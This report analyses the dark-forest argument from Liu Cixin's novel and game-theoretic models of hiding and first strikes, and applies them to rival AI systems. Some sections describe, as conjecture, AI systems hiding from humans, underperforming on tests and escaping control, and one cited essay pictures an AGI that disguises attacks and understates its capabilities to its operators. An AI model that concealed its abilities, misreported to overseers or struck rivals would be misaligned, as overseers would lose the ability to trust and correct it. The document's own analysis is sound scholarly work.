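# Dark-forest reasoning and the hiding of capabilities among rival AI systems

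## The dark-forest argument and the AI systems it might apply to

The dark-forest argument is the claim that when detection invites attack, an agent should hide and should strike any other agent it finds. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, the universe is full of civilizations, but humanity has never found a sign of them because they hide from others that would destroy them. Several writers have since asked whether powerful AI systems with conflicting goals would also hide from one another and attack any they found.

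The novel addresses the Fermi paradox, which is that intelligent life ought to be common but we see no trace of it. In *Xenology*, the astronomer and novelist David Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that a civilization whose settlers traveled from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the galaxy within sixty million years. That is a little over one percent of the Earth's age, so even a single civilization that started early should have reached us long ago. Some people answer that nobody else exists, others that aliens are leaving us alone as a kind of nature reserve, and Liu that they are hiding.

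### The argument in the novel

In the prologue of Liu's *The Dark Forest* (English translation, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests a new subject, "cosmic sociology", to Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist. It would start from a few axioms, as Euclid's geometry does, and she offers two: "Survival is the primary need of civilization", and "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She adds that Luo Ji will need two further ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but she leaves without explaining either, and he works them out himself.

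Ye also assumes that distance hides the complexity inside each society, so a theorist can treat every civilization as a point. Her theory therefore leaves out politics and morals. Chenchen Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, compares this with neorealism, the school of international relations that treats states as similar units seeking survival with no authority above them. The same simplification lets people apply the argument to machines, because if nothing inside the agent matters, it could be a planet, a state or a computer program.

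In Zhang's account, the chain of suspicion begins with one civilization, A, that cannot tell whether another, B, is benevolent or malicious. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B believes about A's opinion of B, and so on without end. These further doubts matter because a peaceful B might still attack out of fear. Talking does not help, because a hostile civilization would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one.

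Liu's own aliens, the Trisolarans, are an odd exception. On their way to invade Earth, they are baffled to learn that "think" and "say" are not synonyms for humans, because they display their own thoughts openly to each other. A chain of suspicion would not easily start between two such beings, since it requires minds that can keep secrets.

Because of the technological explosion, a neighbour's weakness is no reassurance. Changkun Ou, who rebuilt the argument formally in *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), defines the explosion as growth in capability that may be exponential over a period far shorter than a message's round trip. A civilization that had steam engines when the light left it may have weapons by the time a reply arrives.

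With these pieces the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent that finds another cannot learn whether it is peaceful.
2. Waiting to find out is dangerous, because the other may grow in the meantime, and growth on a fixed stock of matter gives the two something to fight over.
3. Survival outranks anything the agent could gain from trade or friendship, so it strikes.
4. Other agents reason the same way, so whoever comes to light can expect a strike. The agent therefore hides.

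The advice to hide therefore depends on a prediction that at least some others will strike. Zhang reports that the novel pictures the result as a dark forest in which every civilization is a hunter with a gun, hiding and shooting at the first sign of other life. Ou shows that the two axioms alone produce only pressure towards conflict, and that getting from there to the dark forest depends on added conditions about information, enforcement and weapons, which the next section discusses.

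The media theorist Bogna Konior (2026) recounts in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* that Liu simulated the development of civilizations in the early 1990s. He programmed 350,000 of them, each reduced to a point, within a radius of 100,000 light-years, and left his 286 computer running for hours. In the simulation, mortal conflict proved unavoidable. A simulation like this works out the consequences of the rules its programmer put in, so it can show that the idea is coherent under those rules, but not that real civilizations follow them.

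Brin had described a related argument, under the name "deadly probes", in his 1983 survey paper *The 'Great Silence'*. In *Xenology* he traces the idea to fiction: Fred Saberhagen's "Berserkers", killing machines that a civilization released by accident, and a variant by Gregory Benford in which a paranoid species deliberately sends out self-replicating probes. Benford's probes listen for new radio traffic and bomb its source. Lecture notes on the 1983 paper suppose that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic, which is enough to empty the sky because the probes copy themselves. The hiding half of the argument also appears there, in a remark that other species who know of the probes may take care not to leak radio waves.

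In Brin's version, most of the threatened civilizations are dead, whereas Liu's galaxy is full of living ones that stay silent. From Earth, either would look like a galaxy that never had anyone in it, so the silence that the argument was meant to explain is weak evidence for it.

### Hiding and striking

An agent can strike without hiding, as a Berserker does, or hide without striking, like a species that switches off its transmitters out of fear. Striking can also undermine hiding, since an attack may reveal the attacker's location to others. Ou finds the case for hiding much more robust because it holds under weak conditions, while striking is the safer choice only when strikes usually succeed. In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), Harvey Dam considers an agent that has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither.

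In this report, "hiding" or "concealment" means keeping others from learning that an agent exists, where it is, what it can do or what it intends. The agent may succeed at some of these and fail at the rest.

- **Existence.** A civilization that never transmits leaves others unaware that there is anyone to look for.
- **Location.** Later in the novel humans and Trisolarans know a good deal about each other, and Luo Ji holds off the invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris to whoever else is listening. He expects strangers to destroy both worlds if he does.
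- **Capability.** Konior opens her chapter *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* with Deng Xiaoping's maxim "Hide your strength and bide your time". Nobody doubted that China existed or where it was.
- **Intention.** After aliens wreck Earth's fleet, five surviving human warships drift together in deep space. Their crews know that the other ships are there and that they are armed. What no commander can know is whether the others mean to fire, and the ships end up attacking one another.

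Dam defines locating an agent as believing that one's own attack might damage it. This definition works equally well for an agent spread over many computers, which has no single position on a map.

A first strike is an attack made before the other side has attacked, and it can be pre-emptive or preventive. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the other side is about to attack, as when the *Natural Selection*, one of the five warships, is hit a few seconds before its own commander would have opened fire. In a preventive attack, the attacker believes the other side will become more dangerous later, as when a state bombs a rival's half-built reactor years before it could supply a weapon. People call both kinds "pre-emptive" in everyday usage and in much of the writing on dark forests.

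Under this distinction, Liu's two further ideas support different kinds of attack. The chain of suspicion is mainly a reason to pre-empt, since the other side may be preparing to attack because it fears that I am. The technological explosion is a reason for prevention, and it would apply even to a neighbour who is harmless and friendly today. Ou's model includes one probability that the other side is hostile now and another that a non-hostile side becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. Adding the second to the first assumes that a civilization which becomes able to destroy its neighbour also becomes willing to. Much of the case for preventive attack depends on this assumption, which Ou acknowledges is a reading of the novel and does not follow from the axioms.

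The last term, equilibrium, means a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Universal shooting may likewise be an equilibrium, because a player may do best to shoot on sight if all the others do. That doesn't show that everyone will shoot, since universal restraint may be an equilibrium too.

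### What rival AI systems would be

In this report, rival AI systems are AI systems, or groups of their copies, that act on their own, have conflicting goals and can damage one another. Their physical situation is quite different from that of a civilization on a planet.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. The file does nothing until someone runs it on hardware, usually specialised chips in a data centre that need electricity and a network connection. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. Copies with the same weights might act as a single side, but two copies with opposed instructions could work against each other.

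Human operators, such as a company or a government, may run the system, in which case the rivalry is partly theirs. A system could also have no operators, if it has escaped human control and runs on machines that nobody supervises. Two systems' goals could conflict because both need the same chips, or because one defends a network that the other has been instructed to break into.

To destroy such a system, an attacker would have to remove every running copy and every stored copy of the weights, since the system could be restored from a single backup. To find it, the attacker would need to know which machines it runs on and where the backups are. A system could hide its existence by running unnoticed on someone else's computers, or hide its capability by doing badly on tests it could pass. It could also grow quickly by acquiring more chips, which is the closest parallel here to a technological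 explosion. A later section discusses whether these similarities are close enough for the argument to hold on one planet.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

Nobody has observed factions of AI systems like these, so what follows is conjecture, and the writers who propose it mostly present it that way. They disagree about whom the systems would be hiding from.

In Konior's version, the AI hides from humans. Her chapter locates human intelligence in the gap between thought and communication, in the ability to decide what to disclose and what to keep secret, and then applies this idea to machines. Since Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, people have expected machine intelligence to reveal itself by talking. According to a review and interview in The Philosophical Salon, Konior points out that a truly intelligent computer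 might stay silent instead. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had already imagined a machine that plays dumb to avoid trouble. A machine that became aware today would find people openly discussing whether to shut it down, and might well choose to keep quiet.

The result is a reverse Turing test that, by definition, no machine could be seen to pass. Konior offers this as a thought experiment, and it is hard to see how it could be anything else, because we would observe the same thing whether a machine was hiding perfectly or had nothing to hide. Her scenario keeps Liu's advice to hide but omits the rest of his argument, so it has no rival AI and no first strike.

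The investor Albert Wenger applies the argument to rival superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a short post on his blog Continuations. He was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, and he draws the opposite conclusion from the nuclear analogy. In his account, the world avoided nuclear war because the secrets of the bomb leaked to Russia, which left two powers able to destroy each other. Many superintelligences might hold one another in check in the same way. He thinks it rather likely that each would also "stay dark", by which he means not gathering so many resources that others notice. He concedes that several of them might gang up on humanity, but he finds the overall picture somewhat reassuring.

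Mutual assured destruction works because each side knows that the other can retaliate, so a system that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Wenger's two ideas are compatible only if the mere suspicion of hidden rivals is enough to restrain a system bent on domination. He may mean this, but his post is too brief to tell.

The bleakest version of the argument appears in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer using the name A. Nobody, about war between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AI systems that match people in every area). The attacker conceals its presence while it maps the target's processors, network connections and backups, then destroys everything at once, possibly within seconds. It disguises the attack as an ordinary technical failure, and it understates its capabilities in reports to its human operators. The author expects some state or company to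 build such a "hunter-killer" deliberately, and holds that a single one would force every other AGI to strike first, no matter how many would rather cooperate. Humans would be the next target because they could build another rival.

The author, A. Nobody, describes the essay as speculation but ends by calling such a war a near certainty. The argument depends mainly on the claim that one rogue makes attack the only rational course for everybody. The author presents this as basic game theory, but in Ou's model restraint remains an equilibrium if hostile agents are few enough or strikes fail often enough. Much of what the essay calls "preemptive" is also preventive in the sense above, because the attacker removes a rival "before it can become a threat".

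The essay lists what would count as evidence, including advanced AI projects that fail irreversibly without apparent cause and weights that appear deliberately corrupted. It also discusses backups, which might lead an attacker to wait until it could confirm that it had found every copy of its rival.

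## When hiding pays and when striking first pays

An agent decides whether to hide before anyone has found it, and whether to strike after it has found another agent. The novel answers both questions from the same axioms, while Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* answers them separately and derives very different conditions for each. Ou checked the mathematics with Lean, a proof-checking program, which settles whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true.

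### What the axioms leave out

The axioms are that survival comes first, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. Ou reads the survival axiom strictly, to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it doesn't. Two civilizations that satisfy both axioms can still live in peace. They would do so if each could verify the other's goodwill, if a third power reliably punished attackers, or if defences were so good that strikes never worked. They might also do so if they dealt with each other often, because each would then have future cooperation to lose.

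A small example shows how frequently rivals must interact for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose each side gets 3 from a round of mutual restraint, 1 from a round of mutual striking, and 5 from striking a side that holds back. Suppose also that a side answers any strike by striking in every later round. Compared with continued restraint, an attacker gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each later round, so restraint is better if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. A civilization that discounts the future at one percent a year gives half weight to something 69 years away. If a round takes as long as a message there and back, it has reason to keep the peace with neighbours up to about 35 light-years away. But the victim can retaliate only if it survives the first strike, so this reasoning supports restraint only where strikes don't destroy their targets.

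To rule out such cases, Ou adds five conditions:

- There is no enforcer: nobody can punish a civilization for breaking an agreement.
- Intentions are unverifiable, so messages leave everyone's estimates where they were.
- Communication is slow, which makes all news old and dealings too rare for the threat of future retaliation to matter much.
- Growth can be sudden, as in the novel's technological explosion.
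- Striking first brings an advantage, at least in some circumstances.

If any one of these five fails, part of the dark-forest conclusion can fail too. Slow communication is the one most obviously specific to outer space, and a later section covers which of the five hold for AI systems on one planet.

The assumption that intentions can't be verified may be the easiest to doubt, even in space. A civilization could try to prove its goodwill by giving up something valuable, such as by irreversibly destroying its own weapons. In Ou's simplest model, this works if a peaceful sender loses no more from the gesture than trust is worth, and a hostile sender loses at least that much. Disarmament seems a reasonable candidate, since weapons are worth more to someone who plans to use them.

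The proofs do not use the axiom about growth and finite matter. Ou suggests only informally that competition for resources would make other civilizations more likely to become threats. A critic who thinks there is plenty of matter for everyone has therefore not yet answered the argument.

### Hiding

Ou compares a civilization that reveals itself with one that hides to find out when hiding is the better choice. Others find the civilization with probability λR if it reveals itself and λH if it hides. Its chance of extinction is ρ0 before it is found and ρD afterward. It loses M if it goes extinct, gains B from contact with others, and loses C by hiding.

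If the civilization reveals itself, its total risk of extinction is λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0. Its expected payoff is minus that risk times M, plus B. If it hides, λH replaces λR, and it pays C instead of gaining B. Subtracting one payoff from the other, hiding is better when

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

The first bracket is how much revealing itself raises a civilization's chance of being found. The second is how much being found raises its risk of extinction. Their product is the extra risk of extinction from revealing itself, and M converts that risk into a loss. The right side is the loss from hiding, which consists of the contact given up and the resources needed to stay hidden.

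Suppose that revealing itself raises a civilization's chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5, and that discovery raises its risk of extinction from 0.01 to 0.07. Revealing itself then adds 0.4 × 0.06, or 0.024, to its risk of extinction. If contact is worth 10 and hiding means a loss of 5, the civilization is better off by 15 if it reveals itself and survives. A civilization that counts its own extinction as a loss of 1,000 should hide, because revealing itself would add an expected loss of 24. One that counts it as a loss of 500 should reveal itself, because the added expected loss would be only 12. The break-even point is 625.

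The figure of 0.07 comes from assuming that one civilization in ten is hostile, strikes succeed seven times in ten, and everybody else holds fire. The case for hiding is therefore robust. Given a few hostile civilizations and a way of hiding that makes discovery less likely, hiding is the better choice for any fixed B and C if M is large enough, whether or not peaceful civilizations fear each other. If strikes are unreliable, M just has to be larger.

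The choice therefore depends heavily on the size of M. Ranking survival first among guaranteed outcomes does not determine how much risk to accept. A civilization might prefer every future in which it lives to every future in which it dies, and still accept a 2.4 percent chance of death for company, just as people accept some risk of death when they drive to see friends. In the example, hiding is the better choice only if extinction is at least about 42 times as bad as losing everything the civilization gives up by hiding.

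When the possible gains and losses are finite, the best policy can also be a mix of hiding and broadcasting. *The Game of Active Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) models societies that want either to communicate with whoever they find or to exploit them. The best frequency of broadcasting in this model is roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency may be tiny, but astronomers scan so many stars that de Vladar still takes the result to favour deliberate broadcasting.

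Ou's inequality also assumes that discovery makes a civilization less safe. If a civilization's visible weapons deter attackers, ρD could be lower than ρ0, and hiding would make it less safe. A later section covers this kind of deterrence.

### Striking first

Suppose two civilizations have found each other, and each must choose between striking and waiting. A strike by either side succeeds with probability q and lowers the striker's payoff by K. Let r be the probability that the other side strikes.

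A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM. A civilization that strikes is safe if its strike succeeds. If the strike fails, which happens with probability 1 − q, the target knows who fired and fires back, and this return strike kills with probability q. The expected loss from striking is therefore (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when

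rqM > (1 − q)qM + K,

or, after dividing by qM, when r is above the threshold

r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

The importance of survival does not by itself justify striking on the slightest suspicion, though it does in the novel, because a failed strike can be fatal too. M therefore appears on both sides of the comparison. As M grows, K/(qM) approaches zero and the threshold falls toward 1 − q, but never below it. If strikes succeed seven times in ten, even an agent that cares only about survival should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 30 percent.

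Part of that chance, r, is the base threat π, the probability that the other side will attack no matter what one does. Ou calculates π by combining the chance of present hostility with the chance of a sudden new threat. If each is five percent, π is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.1. The rest of r depends on what a peaceful neighbour would do, and the neighbour faces the same problem.

This produces two possible equilibria. If no peaceful civilization strikes, r equals π, and waiting is the best reply as long as π is no higher than r*. If every civilization strikes, r equals 1, and striking is the best reply as long as r* is below 1, which requires K to be less than q²M. Both conditions often hold. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but each go after a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Both sides do better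 if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone does worse than if it had struck.

A choice is risk-dominant if it is the better one when the other side is equally likely to strike or to hold back. In Ou's version, the even odds apply to civilizations that are free to choose, while the hostile ones strike regardless. The chance of a strike is then π + (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2. Comparing this with r* when M is large, striking is risk-dominant if

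q > (1 − π)/2.

With π = 0.1, the dividing line is q = 0.45. The table gives an agent's chance of dying on either side of that line, leaving out any other losses from striking.

| Who strikes | Waiting, q = 0.7 | Striking, q = 0.7 | Waiting, q = 0.4 | Striking, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base threat (r = 0.1) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Half of the others as well (r = 0.55) | 0.385 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
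| Everyone (r = 1) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

For both values of q, waiting is better in the top row and striking is better in the bottom row, so mutual restraint and mutual striking are both equilibria. In the middle row, where an agent has no idea what its neighbour will do, it should strike if q is 0.7 and wait if q is 0.4, though waiting is then only slightly better. Mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium only when π exceeds r*, which at π = 0.1 requires strikes to succeed more than nine times in ten.

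Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a good reason in 1993 to expect cautious players in games of this kind to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose that neither side knows q exactly, and that each has its own slightly noisy estimate and strikes if that estimate is above some cut-off. A side whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off can't tell whether the other's estimate is higher or lower, so it faces even odds that the other will strike. It must also be indifferent between striking and waiting. Both conditions hold only when q is (1 − π)/2, the boundary of risk dominance. Ou proves this for the strike game, so a little uncertainty about the weapons is enough to remove the better equilibrium whenever q is above that boundary.

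The payoffs make striking look better than it should. They give striking the same expected loss whether or not the other side was about to strike, so each side in effect assumes that its own strike lands first, which can't be true of both. If a coin toss instead decides whose strike lands first when both fire, then with q = 0.7 each side's chance of dying in a mutual attack rises from 0.21 to about 0.46, and the threshold r* rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. With π = 0.1, striking is then risk-dominant only above q = 0.62. If the two strikes cross in flight, firing does nothing to protect the side that fires. The case for striking first therefore depends on landing first as well as on hitting the target.

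### Why the chain of suspicion can stop

In the novel, the chain of suspicion raises r because even a peaceful neighbour may attack out of fear. One could model this by assuming that a peaceful neighbour attacks with a probability equal to the current level of fear. Fear then climbs towards certainty from any starting point above zero. If π is 0.1, for example, fear rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, then to 0.271, and it passes one half after six steps and nine tenths after twenty-one.

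Across a whole population, fear would turn into attacks at this rate only if the levels of fear at which peaceful civilizations would strike were spread evenly from zero to one. Some of them would then have to be willing to strike at almost no fear, and nothing in the axioms or the five conditions implies that such civilizations exist. Ou assumed this rate in the original version of the article and withdrew the assumption in a September 2026 revision.

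The strike formula gives a better answer. If q is 0.7, a peaceful civilization strikes only when its fear is above 0.3. If all peaceful civilizations are alike and π is 0.1, none strikes, so none has further reason to fear the others, and the chain stops at 0.1. If π is 0.35, they all strike, and the chain reaches certainty in one step. In both cases, further levels of "it thinks that I think" make no difference.

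The chain can also stop partway if civilizations differ in how much fear makes them strike. Suppose a quarter of the peaceful ones would strike at a fear of 0.05, and the rest only at 0.6. Fear rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 and stops there, because that is too low to make the rest strike.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, reached a gloomier result by simulation. In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks because it fears an attack, although both would prefer peace. In their model, each civilization's technology grows along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and shoot. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization may hide, attack or do nothing. The simpler reasoners assume that others act at random, and the more sophisticated ones assume that others are simple reasoners. Selfish civilizations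 always produced a warlike universe. Even civilizations that would rather not destroy anyone sometimes attacked first when they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want later.

Their assumption that an attack arrives at once and always destroys a weaker target largely explains this. When q is 1, Ou's threshold drops to K/M, so only the cost of striking deters an attacker. Kuusela and Roy treat that cost as mainly moral, because the weapon would be cheap by comparison, so nothing would stop an attacker with no scruples. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Ou's, which also makes striking attractive when strikes never fail.

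### What spreads in a simulated population

Ou also ran a simulation to see which behaviours would spread if successful civilizations left more descendants. One hundred civilizations sit at fixed, random positions on a flat map whose opposite edges join up. Two inherited traits determine whether a civilization broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it finds. A fixed share are hostile and strike regardless of their inherited traits. A civilization can find another only after the other's light has reached it, and broadcasters are much easier to find than hiders.

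Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed with probability q. If a strike fails, the target strikes back, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a survivor's descendant replaces it, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be the parent. Traits mutate in two percent of births.

Ou ran each setting twelve times, with 3,000 steps per run. When a tenth of the civilizations were hostile and q was 0.7, the share that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in every run, as the hiding inequality predicts. When no civilizations were hostile and contact was valuable enough, most kept broadcasting.

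Striking, by contrast, died out, ending at 2 percent or less in every run, even though the table above shows it as the safer choice for these numbers. The formula applies to two civilizations that have found each other, but in the simulation detection was rarely mutual. Most of a striker's victims had not yet found it and could not attack it. For such a target, r is close to zero, but a failed strike still brings a return shot. The strikers lost more through failed strikes and exposure than they gained by removing the occasional real threat.

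Striking survived only when Ou made conditions very favourable to it, with 30 percent of civilizations hostile, strikes that succeeded 95 percent of the time, and no risk that anyone else would see them. Under the formula, striking should be the only equilibrium in that setting, since the base threat of 0.3 is far above the threshold of 0.05. But strikers ended as a majority of the non-hostile civilizations in only four of the twelve runs, and their share was between 15 and 85 percent in eleven.

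In Ou's simulation, behaviour spreads by inheritance through a population fixed at one hundred, and civilizations do not grow or form alliances. In a second simulation, where civilizations reason and grow to different strengths, strong ones attack weak ones, as a later section describes. But one-sided detection still leaves a serious gap in the novel's argument, regardless of how civilizations acquire their strategies. An agent that is good at hiding will often see others who have not seen it. The better it hides, the less it has to gain from striking them in self-defence, at least until they become able to find it.

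### Where other models disagree

Several other writers have modeled the dark forest as a game and reached different conclusions, mostly because their assumptions differ about the target's ability to retaliate.

*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that attacking first would be our risk-dominant strategy in a first contact with aliens, because their language would be so hard to translate that we could not communicate with them. According to Dam, the paper starts with a Cold War game in which the two superpowers are the only players and war is risk-dominant, then argues informally that first contact would be similar. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis add that it might be premature to conclude that we ought to attack first.

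Ou would agree that risk dominance is the right criterion when two sides cannot talk, because they cannot agree to play the better equilibrium. The disagreement is over which choice is risk-dominant. The payoffs assumed in the Cold War game already determine the answer, but in Ou's model it depends on q, and nobody knows q for a strike across interstellar space. If q is below about one half, leaving the aliens alone is the risk-dominant choice.

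*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses several games from Liu's novels. In the survival game, Earth and Trisolaris know of each other and know that there may be other civilizations. A civilization that reveals its position risks being destroyed by the other side or by a stranger, and staying hidden is strictly dominant, meaning it is better whatever anyone else does. Ou reaches the weaker conclusion that hiding is better if M is large enough compared with B + C. Navarro and Pereau get the stronger result because they assume that being revealed leads to destruction and that contact brings no benefit large enough to make up for it.

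In another of their games, several civilizations have discovered the same planet, and any of them can destroy it anonymously. This is a volunteer's dilemma, because each wants the planet gone but would prefer somebody else to do it. If a civilization gains v from the planet's removal and loses c by launching the attack, it is indifferent about launching when the chance that nobody else will launch is c/v. In the standard version of this dilemma, extra players make an attack a little less likely, because each relies more on the others to launch. If c is a fifth of v, the chance that at least one civilization launches is 96 percent with two players, and it falls toward 1 − c/v, or 80 percent, as the number of players grows. Dam quotes Navarro and Pereau as concluding that "a world-killer will always emerge", but a probability of 80 percent doesn't support "always".

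Navarro and Pereau's volunteer's dilemma gives a different result from Ou's selection simulation, where strikers mostly disappear, because its attackers are anonymous. They risk only the resources they spend on the weapon, while Ou's attackers risk a return strike and usually being noticed by others. Navarro and Pereau also assume that every civilization wants the planet destroyed, whereas a peaceful civilization in Ou's model wants only to survive.

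Kwan Hong Tan's *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (2026) is closest to Ou. In Tan's model, as Dam summarizes it, a civilization that has detected another strikes first if and only if μ is at least C/D. Most naturally, μ is the probability it assigns to the other being hostile, C is the cost of a first strike (not Ou's cost of hiding), and D is the damage the strike would prevent. If C covers only the weapon and D is the loss of a whole civilization, the threshold is close to zero, so almost any suspicion is enough for a strike.

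Ou's threshold, r*, is a ratio of the same kind. It is the expected cost of striking, (1 − q)qM + K, divided by the expected damage from an attack, qM. So the two models agree if and only if C includes the danger of a failed strike.

Tan and Ou still compare different quantities with the threshold. Tan's μ, a belief about hostility, covers only neighbours that mean harm, while Ou's r also covers peaceful neighbours that strike out of fear. Because of that fear, Ou's model has two equilibria, whereas a simple cut-off in μ gives one answer. Tan and Ou agree that a dark forest requires an effective first strike. Both derive their thresholds for only two civilizations, and Tan deliberately leaves out third parties.

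## How unseen third parties change the choice to strike

With only two agents, only the target can retaliate against a strike. But Liu's forest is full of other hunters, and a shot may reveal the shooter's position to them. If they fire at whatever they find, as the dark-forest argument implies, an agent that strikes to protect itself risks being attacked by them.

In the earlier example, strikes succeed seven times in ten, return fire kills a striker with probability 0.21, and striking is better if the chance of being attacked is above 30 percent. Suppose a stranger also sees the strike and kills the striker one time in ten. The striker's chance of dying rises to 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.1 = 0.289, and the threshold for striking rises to 0.289/0.7, or about 41 percent. If the stranger kills the striker more than about 62 percent of the time, holding fire is better even when the agent is certain that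 its neighbour will attack.

### Witnesses and bait

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the lessons of nuclear deterrence to a civilization considering a preventive attack. Even if the attack leaves no survivors, other civilizations may notice it, and they have good reason to fear the attacker. The attacker therefore has to be fairly sure that no civilization it has failed to detect will retaliate.

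Intelligent species are probably rare, so any nearby third civilization that witnesses a strike is more likely to be a colony of the victim's species, or of the attacker's own, than a third species. The victim's colonies would probably be in touch with the victim and could warn others. The attacker's colonies might also turn against the attacker, because they compete with it for the same habitats and because anyone who retaliates might not distinguish between them.

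An attacker might look for a victim close enough to hit before it learns to retaliate. But if neighbours are that close, civilizations must be common, and more of them will be watching. Korhonen estimates that even a million evenly spaced civilizations would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its strike landed.

The target may also be bait. A civilization that worries about hostile neighbours could build a decoy that gives off the signals of a weaker civilization, and destroy anyone who attacks the decoy.

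Korhonen's formula calculates an attacker's chance of escaping punishment by multiplying four probabilities: that the attacker has identified the right targets, that it hits them, that it permanently destroys their ability to retaliate, and that no third party is able and willing to respond. If each is 95 percent, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.185. At 90 percent it is 0.34. These inputs are assumed. Third parties account for little of the result, since the first figure would still be 0.143 without them. The formula also leaves out the risk of not attacking, so it can't show that restraint is safer. The online essay *Colder Wars* reaches the opposite conclusion, that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are all but guaranteed.

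A witness might also do nothing. Firing at the attacker could expose the witness, and each witness would rather another did it. Korhonen accepts that firing is risky, but thinks a witness would see the risk differently once the attacker had shown that it strikes first.

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, makes a similar objection using Liu's image. In a passage that Dam quotes, a hunter who shoots a child may draw out more capable hunters looking for the shooter. Yu keeps Liu's advice to hide but drops his advice to strike. In Yu's view, a civilization that discovers another should reduce its outside contact and neither observe the other nor try to eliminate it.

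### When the list of neighbours may be incomplete

Korhonen and Yu make a mostly qualitative argument, while Dam calculated how likely third-party interference must be before it can overturn the case for striking.

Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume a fixed set of players, which Dam calls a closed roster. On an open roster, an agent can never be certain that it knows of every other agent, though a thorough search may make it nearly sure that it has missed nobody nearby. Any agent it has missed may learn what it does and respond, after a delay that depends on distance.

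In Dam's model, an agent has found one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. The agent wants only to survive as long as possible. Nobody attacks it in the first step, which is followed by n more steps. The value of a course of action is the expected number of steps that begin with the agent still in existence. An unseen agent "acts" if it attacks the agent, strikes the neighbour, or helps the agent survive.

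Suppose the agent knows that its neighbour will attack in every later step. It survives a step without attacks with probability a = 0.9. The neighbour's attack kills it with probability h = 0.99, and its own strike kills the neighbour with probability s = 0.9. With two later steps there are three in all. Whatever the agent does, it is there at the start of the first and has a 0.9 chance of being there at the start of the second. Only its chance of reaching the third depends on its choice:

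- **Doing neither.** The agent also has to survive the neighbour's attack, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.0081. The total is 1.91 steps.
- **Striking.** Nine times in ten the neighbour is gone before it can attack, so the agent's chance is 0.81 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.730. The total is 2.63 steps.

The gain from striking, m, is 0.722 steps. It is hard to think of a better case for a first strike.

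In the worst case for striking, one unseen agent destroys the neighbour in the first step, so the agent has no need to strike. Another kills the agent if it struck, but if it held back, helps it so that it is almost certain to survive the next step. Striking then gives the agent barely more than 1.9 steps and holding back gives nearly 2.8, so the agent loses almost 0.9 by striking. With n later steps, the loss can come arbitrarily close to a(n − 1), because the agent survives the first step with probability a and helpers can then keep it alive for the rest.

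If the agent gives probability w to unseen agents acting, and they act in this worst way, its expected gain from striking is (1 − w)m − wa(n − 1). Striking is therefore sure to be the better choice only while w is no higher than

m/(m + a(n − 1)).

In the example this is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

The threshold is below one half for every course, whatever the agent knows about its neighbour. When nobody else acts, any course that the agent doesn't know to be fatal gives more than 1 + a steps, and none gives more than 1 + a + a(n − 1). The advantage of one such course over another is therefore always less than a(n − 1), so the possible loss from interference is always larger than the gain when nobody else acts.

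With two hundred later steps, the threshold falls to 0.039. The gain from striking levels off at about 7.3 extra steps of survival, because the agent still has a one-in-ten chance of dying from other causes in each step. Helpers who removed those dangers could give it another 179 steps. The fall therefore comes entirely from the possibility of very powerful helpers. If unseen agents can attack but not help, the threshold is about 0.47 for both two steps and two hundred. If help can raise the chance of surviving a step only from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold over two hundred steps is about 0.30.

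### A bound against the worst belief

When the chance of interference is above the threshold, there is some belief about the unseen agents under which another course would be better than striking. That belief may be a strange one, so exceeding the threshold doesn't make striking wrong.

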